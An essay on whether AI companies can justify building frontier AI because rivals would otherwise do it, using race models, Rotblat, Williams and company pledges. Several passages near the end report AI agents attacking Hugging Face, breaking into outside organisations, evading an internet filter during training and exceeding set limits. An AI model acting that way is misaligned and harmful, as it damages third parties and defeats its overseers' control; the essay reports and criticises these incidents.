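Chinese models appear to trail Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, scored Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro that month, slightly higher than two other Chinese models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

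The gap is about 12 points, but a single release can change it a lot. On 7 September the top American models scored 53, and Xiaomi's model would have been only about 7 points behind them. Anyone can download the three Chinese models, so the comparison could miss a stronger model that a Chinese company keeps to itself. American companies also have unreleased models.

Points on an index don't convert neatly into months. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the West could adopt the slowdown Amodei wants without losing its lead. If six months is about right, the United States has a little room to slow down, but it could not stop for years without an agreement.

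Even so, the gap does little to explain why any particular American company has to build AI. Alberto names Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier. If either closed, the other would still be ahead of China. The appeal to China is an argument about what the United States should do as a country. A company that uses it to defend its own work has to add that the other American companies could not keep the lead, or that they would be dangerous in some other way, which would make an American competitor the "someone worse."

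The argument depends on a Chinese lead being very dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

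The appeal to China tends to conflate two dangers in the warnings, both of which Amodei fears. One is that a government will use AI to oppress or conquer people, in which case it matters very much which government has it. The other is that nobody will be able to control the AI. A careless American company is then as dangerous as a careless Chinese one, and racing makes carelessness more likely on both sides. Someone who gives a high probability to losing control should therefore find the appeal to China less persuasive than someone who mainly fears misuse.

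His September proposal tries to deal with both. He would slow the American companies down, on condition that China does not overtake them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs to prevent that: limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The concern about distillation implies that Chinese companies get some of their progress from American models. To that extent, an American slowdown would slow China too, so the claim that China would carry on at full speed is too strong.

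### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the Second World War began, gave the reply that someone worse would build the atomic bomb, and then acted on it when the facts changed. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that he had qualms about working on the bomb but feared that German scientists would build one, and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. He joined the American project at Los Alamos early in 1944.

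Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to make a bomb. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he left in December. Most of his colleagues stayed. By his account, some were curious to see whether the physics would work and wanted to put off any argument about using the bomb until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

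Rotblat's example suggests a question for anyone who says a worse rival forces him to build: what would he have to learn about the rival to stop? If nothing he learned would make him stop, the rival isn't his reason. The colleagues who stayed may have been honest about Germany in 1939 or 1942, but they had since found other reasons to continue. A large project offers many, including salaries, friendships and an interesting problem that is nearly solved. Krueger mentioned both the desire to make "tons of money" and the belief that somebody else would do it.

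The comparison with AI is imperfect. Germany turned out to have no serious bomb project, whereas anyone can download the Chinese models and test them. Rotblat's departure also didn't stop the work, since the Americans tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. An AI company head could fairly say that quitting wouldn't stop AI either. Whether a person should leave even when leaving changes nothing is a moral question, separate from the factual premises.

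Anthropic did name a finding that would change its course. *Core views* describes a "pessimistic" scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. In that case, the company wrote, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This condition is about the danger itself, and it is harder to apply than Rotblat's, which was about a rival and required only one piece of news from Germany. Anthropic would have to recognise that a problem is insoluble while its own researchers are still making progress on parts of it.

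### Whether taking part helps, and how much it speeds things up

A careful company might improve the outcome through its research, which others can copy, and through its example, which others may feel they have to match. Amodei calls the second a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In a small instance of this in September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. A campaign group probably could not have got that promise from OpenAI in a weekend. The value of these commitments depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether both companies keep their word.

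The software researcher Andy Matuschak was not persuaded by Anthropic's general case. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, he complains that the company doesn't discuss how its actions will affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to the safety work it publishes. He also objects that it leaves out incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, so a company that says it will resist that pressure should tell its readers how.

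Anthropic has since been fairly open about one source of that pressure. It says in *Claude's Constitution* that commercial success is central to its mission, because the money pays for research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. This is a reasonable account of how a company gets influence, but it also means that almost anything that increases Anthropic's sales can count as helping safety. Outsiders therefore learn little from being told that a product serves the mission.

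To its credit, Anthropic at first showed some restraint on speed. It acknowledged in *Core views* that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it must make every effort to avoid this. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so the episode supports two of Anthropic's premises, that it would hold back and that somebody else would go ahead.

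Studying a frontier model and selling it are separate decisions. The research argument in *Core views* justifies training large models, and perhaps staying close to the frontier, but it doesn't by itself justify releasing a stronger product than anyone else has.

By September 2026 Anthropic was no longer holding back. Karpf describes it as winning the race, ahead of OpenAI and profitable for two quarters in a row. A leader can't plausibly say, as a company in third place can, that it is only keeping up with a pace set by others, because the others are trying to catch it. But the leader can also slow down by up to the length of its lead without letting anyone worse get ahead, which it couldn't do when it was behind.

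Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But Amodei wrote in the September essay, as quoted by The Indian Express, that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" and using the time on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. By the same reasoning, a company that had brought dangerous AI forward by a year or two would have greatly increased that risk, and would need to have done a lot of good in other ways to make up for it.

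## Testing the reply as a collective-action argument

Amodei wants the whole AI industry to slow down, but Anthropic is still building while he waits for the others to agree. A person can want a rule that binds everybody and still have good reason not to follow it alone, so his position need not be the contradiction many people see in it.

The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey as an example of a collective-action problem. In 1969 a player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, they would all wear them and nobody would mind. Many players thought a helmet would make them play slightly worse, so anyone who wore one alone gave his opponents an edge. Only a rule could protect him without putting him at a disadvantage.

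Scher and colleagues think that AI leaders who fear catastrophe are stuck in a collective-action problem, in which people who each choose sensibly for themselves end up with a result that none of them wants.

A company head who uses the hockey player's defence has to meet four conditions. Stopping alone must do little good, since otherwise he should just stop. He must prefer a world in which everyone holds back, himself included, to one in which everyone races. If he wants a rule that binds only his rivals, he is asking for an advantage. He also has to work for a rule that binds everyone, because a player who votes against requiring helmets can't then blame the league for not requiring them. And he shouldn't race any harder than his rivals force him to.

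### A game between two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows when the defence works. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 5 each. If both hold back, they get 6 each, which is slightly more because neither has to rush. But if at least one company races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each company loses 20.

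To find what a company can expect, take its share of the prize and subtract 20 × p whenever at least one company races.

| What the companies do | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both race | 3 each | −1 each |
| Only one races | Racer 8, other −2 | Racer 4, other −6 |

In the first case, the danger is 10%. If the rival holds back, a company gains 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gains 3 by racing and loses 2 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet they end up with 3 each when they could have had 6 each by holding back.

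At 30%, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, since losing 1 is better than losing 6. But if the rival holds back, holding back now yields 6 and racing yields only 4. This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to hold back if it is sure that the other will. Both companies racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, because in either case neither company gains by changing its choice alone.

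The switch comes at p = 20%, where a lone racer does as well as a company in a mutual pause (10 − 20p = 6).

The more dangerous the race, the less sure a company needs to be that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to hold back too. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 5 ÷ (1 + 20p). If the danger p is 20%, the company would have to be certain. At 30% it needs to be about 71% sure, and at 50% only about 45% sure.

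This is awkward for a leader who warns loudly. If he thinks the danger is 10%, he can say that racing is the only rational choice whatever anyone else does, but if he thinks it is 30%, he can say only that he races because he doesn't trust the others to hold back. That may well be true, but a promise can solve that problem, provided each side can check that the other is keeping it.

He needs a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow or stop if named others do the same. It doesn't oblige him to stop alone, so the hockey player's defence is no reason to refuse it. At 30%, a company that breaks the promise while the other keeps it lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4, so the two companies need inspectors but no fines. At 10%, breaking it raises the payoff from 6 to 8, so they also need a penalty of more than 2.

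### How bad, how good, and who believes it

The 20% threshold depends on the invented payoffs. They count the death of everyone as a loss of 20, only twice the size of the prize, which is implausibly small. If the loss were 40, the threshold would be 10%, and if it were 400, the threshold would be 1%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, gives a general formula for a similar game. It assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, W to winning and −D to doom. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei has never given a figure below 10% for his own version of catastrophe. The post concludes that, given what the leaders themselves believe,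 an agreement should be possible as far as the game theory goes, but it makes no claim about the politics.

The post is partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who argued that the nuclear precedent doesn't apply to superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear superintelligence think building it and firing it are the same act. A side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless p(doom) was "well north of 50%". The author replies that the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve Ash's other worry, that a rival might build in secret. The author agrees that verification is the hard part.

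Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, has a different objection. He thinks governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lead of months might decide who dominates the world. In the game, whatever raises p would also raise the prize. If the sole winner's prize were 20 instead of 10, the switch would come at 70%.

The prize may look even larger to the person deciding. A commenter on the post pointed out that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author thought government officials don't reason that way but that heads of AI companies "very well might". If so, a leader could sincerely fear catastrophe and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but he would have to admit that he was racing for the prize, which is a much less attractive defence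 than saying that his rivals force him to race.

Only benefits that go to the winner alone count in this argument. If AI cures cancer, patients benefit whichever company built it, so the cure doesn't give one company a reason to beat another, though it is a reason to object to a very long pause, because people would die waiting.

The game also assumes that both companies agree about the danger, but in reality they don't. Suppose one leader puts p at 30% and the other at 10%. The less worried leader will race whatever the other does. The worried one knows this, so she races too, and no promise between them will hold without a penalty for breaking it. Amodei could fairly say that he is in this position with Zuckerberg, who doesn't share his fears. A pact among the worried companies would then not be enough, and the rule would have to come from a government that can bind the others.

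### What the race models add

Researchers have built more careful models of an AI race. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

Each team in the model has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, which is how much they mind a rival winning. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

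In one case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Enmity is 1, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible team to the strongest. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the danger disappears. This is relevant to the chain of AI companies whose founders distrusted an existing one, because each new company added a competitor and some also added a feud.

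More information makes things worse in this model. When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, which is not very cautious if the lead is narrow. AI companies today are probably closer to this case than to knowing nothing about each other, since public rankings compare their models within days of release. Checking promises also requires information, but of a different kind. An inspector can report that a company is keeping its word without revealing to rivals how good its unreleased models are.

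The model leaves out two things that matter for the replacement reply. All the teams follow the same rule for choosing safety, so no team is more careful than the others and would make a better winner. The teams also can't decide not to build, so the model can't show when a mutual pause would hold.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do give the players that choice, though their players are states. People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

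Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a rival's data centres before the project is finished if the rival's superintelligence would leave it defenceless. A machine that could defeat every army would also be about the worst thing to lose control of, and the very fast progress needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to learn to control it. Even if the machine stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country. States that understood these risks would prefer a mutual halt to a race, so Katzke and Futerman call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

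They also show how a state that knows the danger could still race. The United States, for example, might be about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds off. If the United States considers a dominant China as bad as a machine out of control, it will build. An agreement that brought China's chance below 10% would reverse that choice.

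Katzke and Futerman doubt that a public promise would be enough between states, because the embarrassment of breaking it is small compared with the risk of destruction. They put more trust in inspection, although inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn its military secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, since it would need the largest data centres, but they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less optimistic on this point, noting that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

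An argument about states applies only partly to companies. A company that loses the race loses money and influence but does not risk invasion, so it should need less reassurance than a state. Governments can also inspect and fine companies, whereas no authority has that power over the United States and China. On the other hand, a company head answers to shareholders, and rivals who agree to limit what they sell may break competition law. A government rule is therefore more promising for companies than a private pact, at least within one country.

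*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which the reward for speeding up depends partly on how much more coming first is worth than coming second. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first but doesn't guarantee it. Two countries that go at the same pace have an equal chance. If one speeds up, the slower one's chance falls to x. The reward for speeding up alone is then (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and the slower country still has a 20% chance, the reward is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected damage from rushing is below 3, and in an assurance game if it is above.

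A leader who says the prize forces him to race has to show that racing greatly improves his chance of winning it and that second place is much worse than first. If a company that came second could copy most of the winner's work within months, even a small danger would be enough reason for the companies to hold back together.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The threat that cheating in one round will start a race in the next can then keep both countries cooperating, even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat works only while AGI still seems far off and steady progress is reasonably rewarding in the meantime, because the winner faces no later round in which it could be punished. If that is right, leaders who expect very powerful AI within a few years should hurry to make their promises.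 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) also finds that adding risks that build up over time to a race model could make cooperation possible.

### Whether anyone should hold back alone

In the two-company game, holding back alone is never the better choice, however high the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a different result. In its model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety but might still win. The threshold for pausing is higher if the rival races than if the rival also pauses.

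By their formulas, for two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing alone becomes the better choice at about 8.9 times. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In this model, a leader who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as a safe win is good should therefore put safety first, even if his rival doesn't.

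The results differ because a cautious player can achieve more in one model than in the other. In the two-company game, the rival's racing creates the same danger whether or not you join in, so staying out doesn't make anyone safer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the cautious player has some chance of winning, and if it wins, it prevents the catastrophe. They also find an uncomfortable middle case in which it is rational for the front-runner to pause, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

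All these models treat the rival's choices as a matter of strategy, but in an assurance game much depends on what each side believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race that everyone could lose. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute has used this announcement to argue against a moratorium. We can't infer the Chinese government's intentions from one company's plan, but an American leader who wanted a reason to distrust China could use it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a leader who tells Congress that China is racing flat out may help to cause such a race.

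### Marginal risk

Holding back alone can make sense if a second racer adds to the danger, a possibility the two-company game left out. With the payoffs above, a company whose rival is already racing gains 5 by joining in. A catastrophe is a loss of 20, so the company should stay out if joining would add more than 25 percentage points to the risk, since 25% of 20 is 5. If the loss were 200, the threshold would be 2.5 points.

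We need to know, then, the marginal risk, which is the change in total risk that one company's decision to build makes. The replacement reply is the claim that this change is negative, meaning that the world is safer with the company than without it.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if other companies lead and 10% if a careful company leads. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters, it leads 30% of the time. The total risk is then:

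0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

The company's entry cuts the risk by 3 points, but it also gives the other companies a reason to hurry. If their extra speed adds 3 points, the benefit is gone, and if it adds 5, the risk rises by 2 points overall.

The 3-point reduction also depends on how careful the company really is. If the risk when it leads is 18% rather than 10%, its entry cuts the total by only 0.6 points, and a slight increase in speed would cancel that. Its entry could also cut the total by more than 3 points. If its example led the others to take more care, so that the risk when they lead fell from 20% to 18%, the total would drop to 15.6%.

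The calculation assumes that somebody will race. Suppose instead that without the careful company there had been a one-in-five chance of a binding slowdown that cut the risk to 5%. The risk without the company would then have been 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20%, which is also 17%. If the company's entry destroyed that chance, perhaps by making the race look respectable, it would not have reduced the risk at all. But if its warnings made a slowdown more likely, its entry would have reduced the risk by more than 3 points.

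Even if a company is right about its marginal effect on risk, the total risk can be intolerable. In the example, the careful company has made the world safer, but the chance of catastrophe is still about one in six. "We reduce the risk" and "what we are all doing is far too dangerous" can both be true, and a leader who believes both has a strong reason to want everyone to stop. When a leader talks about the company's marginal effect, a voter is entitled to ask about the total risk.

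There is very little evidence on how much risk a new company adds by speeding up the others. Google's hurry to release Bard after ChatGPT shows only that one company's release can change another's timing. The closest thing to an estimate is a model by Armstrong and colleagues. In it, an extra team always raises the danger when teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, and when they know everybody's. When each team knows only its own ability, an extra team raises the danger if cutting corners matters a lot to winning. It lowers the danger if ability matters much more, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The model's teams are imaginary and all equally careful, so its results don't provide an estimate of how much risk Anthropic adds.

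Speed might not always add risk, either. Abraham and colleagues assume it does, but they mention that a faster race could cause minor accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the whole industry. Even so, a company could hardly justify moving faster by arguing that its accidents would be useful.

Public rankings give some evidence of how likely a company is to lead, and outside evaluators can test whether it is more careful than its rivals. Its effect on how fast those rivals move is harder to measure, because that depends on why they made their decisions. Their internal records might show whether they brought a release forward because of a competitor, and a legislature could ask for those records. Without them, a company that says its presence makes the world safer is relying on its own estimate of how much it speeds up its rivals, which it has an incentive to underestimate.

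### George the chemist

Even if the guess is right and the careful company cuts the risk by 3 points, its founders may have done wrong, according to a line of thought that the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous in 1973.

In Williams's story, George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is against such weapons. The colleague answers that refusing won't close the laboratory. He also knows that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

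A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good and harm they cause, will say that George should take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and was sure that it wasn't obviously right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others from doing. Telling George that he must help make the weapons because someone else would make them faster treats his deepest convictions as just one more consideration to weigh against the others.

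If George could save lives by taking the weapons job, refusing it to keep his own conscience clear looks self-indulgent. Williams answered in a later essay that a man can refuse because of what the work is, without thinking about his own purity. He also accepted that consequences can matter. In a companion story, a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a traveller shoots one of them himself, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that the traveller should shoot. Someone who believes that his company will prevent extinction could say that his case is more like the traveller's than George's, though the traveller knew for certain what the captain would do.

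Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, but he thought people were too quick to say "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", which he used as the title of a 1975 paper. In his best-known example, a hundred hungry bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The bandits feel ashamed, so the next time each of them takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he harmed nobody, even though the villagers end up as hungry as before.

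Glover's answer was that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even though nobody can perceive that share. The example applies better to the claim that one company barely speeds up the AI race than to the claim that another company would take its place. If each of five companies brings dangerous AI forward by a few months, each can say that a few months hardly matter, but together they may have taken away more than a year that the world could have used to prepare. The example doesn't refute a bandit who says that if he stayed at home, another would take exactly the same beans. On Glover's approach, he is right that the same beans would be taken, but he should still ask whether his refusal might have persuaded some of the others to stay at home too.

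The hockey player who went without a helmet risked his own skull in a game he had chosen to play, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk. A surgeon who believes an operation will improve a patient's odds still needs the patient's consent. So even if the replacement reply is true, it is a poor reason to let company heads decide by themselves.

George's case is also stronger than an AI founder's in two ways. His laboratory already existed and had one vacancy, so by taking the job he would keep a more zealous man out of it. The founders of a new AI company create another laboratory, while the zealous men keep their jobs at the old ones. George would also do good by working slowly. A company that says it must stay at the frontier to have any influence can't work slowly for long, because it would fall behind and lose the influence that was its reason for building.

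## Comparing a company's conduct with its warnings

If George had taken the job and said he was there to slow the weapons research down, his colleagues could have checked whether he worked slowly. Outsiders can't see what an AI company's leaders believe, but they can similarly compare the company's conduct with what someone would do if they believed both that AI might cause a catastrophe and that a less careful company would otherwise build it.

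Anyone comparing a company's conduct with its warnings has to choose the tests before looking at the evidence. Any large company does some admirable things and some shabby ones, so a person who reads the record first will tend to choose tests that confirm what they already thought.

### What a believer would do

JD Vance, the American vice president, had simple advice for the companies in September 2026. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, in a remark that The Week quotes, "stop." But someone who believes the replacement reply won't stop alone, because he thinks that would hand the work to somebody worse. Carrying on therefore can't count against him by itself. We should still expect him to do five things:

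1. make a public conditional commitment, which says what he would stop, who else would have to stop, and who would check
2. take precautions that cost the company money or part of its lead
3. let in outside inspectors who can publish what they find
4. keep earlier promises, including inconvenient ones
5. avoid needless acceleration, which means going no faster than his rivals force him to

Leaders who make a commitment conditional on their rivals' agreement give up almost nothing unless the rivals agree, so leaders who believe their own warnings have little reason to withhold one. A company's precautions are better evidence of that belief if it would not have taken them anyway to protect its sales or avoid a lawsuit. Inspectors matter because these leaders defend their work by saying they are more careful than their rivals, and without inspectors the public has only their word for it. A company's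 record of keeping its promises matters because companies can end a race only by trusting each other's new ones.

Needless acceleration is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what rivals would have done. A company may have to release a model to catch up. It needs a stronger justification for releasing one that puts it ahead, or for taking on debts that only fast growth can repay.

No single failure shows that a leader doesn't believe his warning, and a company might do all five things for other reasons.

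### Two old promises about stopping

OpenAI promised in its *Charter* of April 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The *Charter* suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise fits the replacement reply well, since a company that builds AI only because its rivals are worse should no longer need to build it once a good rival is ahead. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Cyprus Mail reported. By the end of that month, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, which has always presented itself as safety-conscious, was five points ahead of Astra's early-September score on the Artificial Analysis index. So it is reasonable to ask whether the promise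 now applies.

OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't aligned with the right values, isn't close to AGI, or isn't ahead. OpenAI decides these questions itself, and it has never announced that a rival met the conditions. It is therefore hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking the promise, or to imagine how an outsider could ever show that it had.

Anthropic made a plainer promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies on published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

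Anthropic's reason was again the replacement reply, that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is consistent with what the company says elsewhere, but it could have made the same argument in 2023. Perhaps Anthropic hoped that its rivals would copy the pledge. If so, it could have written "if our rivals do the same" into the first version, and it would not have broken a promise.

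The change is also awkward for Anthropic, because if lacking a lead is a reason not to pause, that reason no longer applies to a company that has one. Five points on an index may not be a significant lead, but Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

### What Anthropic would stop for

In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to a conditional commitment. Its *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing more and more of its AI development to AI systems, a trend that could end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms.

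Anthropic cited arms-control treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for its proposal, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The magazine said the proposal gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

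Giansiracusa was guessing at a motive, but Anthropic's offer was clearly short on specifics. A more specific offer, invented here for comparison, might read: "We will train no model larger than our present one for six months, starting on the day that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba sign the same promise and let inspectors check their data centres." Altman could accept, refuse or negotiate that offer, and a refusal would be public, whereas the offer Anthropic actually made didn't require him to do anything.

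By November it was no longer clear that Amodei, Anthropic's head, wanted a joint pause. In the second of his essays on pacing, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that if they ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

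A pause that included China would remove the first reason but leave the other two. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore repeats a request by another blogger, Scott Alexander, that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not. If so, Amodei can use the hockey player's defence to justify refusing to slow down alone, but not to explain why he hasn't stopped, because he doesn't want everyone to stop. The June and November statements may still be consistent if Anthropic meant a short pause and Amodei was rejecting a long one.

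Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that AI couldn't be made safe. A company's promise to stop if it comes to believe this is worth little unless it says in advance what evidence would convince it.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some work in 2026. After OpenAI learned in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models OpenAI was preparing to release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

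Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a computer network, in which a model practises.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September. An agent in training had got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional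 safeguards.

These pauses don't prove that the leaders believe their warnings. Each followed an accident, and a company that feared nothing worse than lawsuits would also stop a system that had just broken into somebody else's computers. Zuckerberg, who doesn't share the leaders' fears, argued in a post quoted by Cyprus Mail that companies can be trusted to set their own pace because they face "significant liability if their models cause harm".

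We learn more from a pause if the company began it before anything had gone wrong, or continued it after fixing the problem. The August pause doesn't do well by this standard. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the launch that it gets harder to understand exactly what models can do as they become more capable.

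OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The company gave up a planned launch before the model had harmed anyone outside. It also had a commercial reason, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. And giving up one version may not slow a company down for long. Within weeks, the blogger Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a 6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

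OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work while their competitors carried on, and both remained competitive. The pauses lasted only two or three weeks, but they are evidence against the claim that a company can never stop any work alone without losing its ability to compete.

### September 2026 as a worked case

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents might do.

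Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't come strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators this access.

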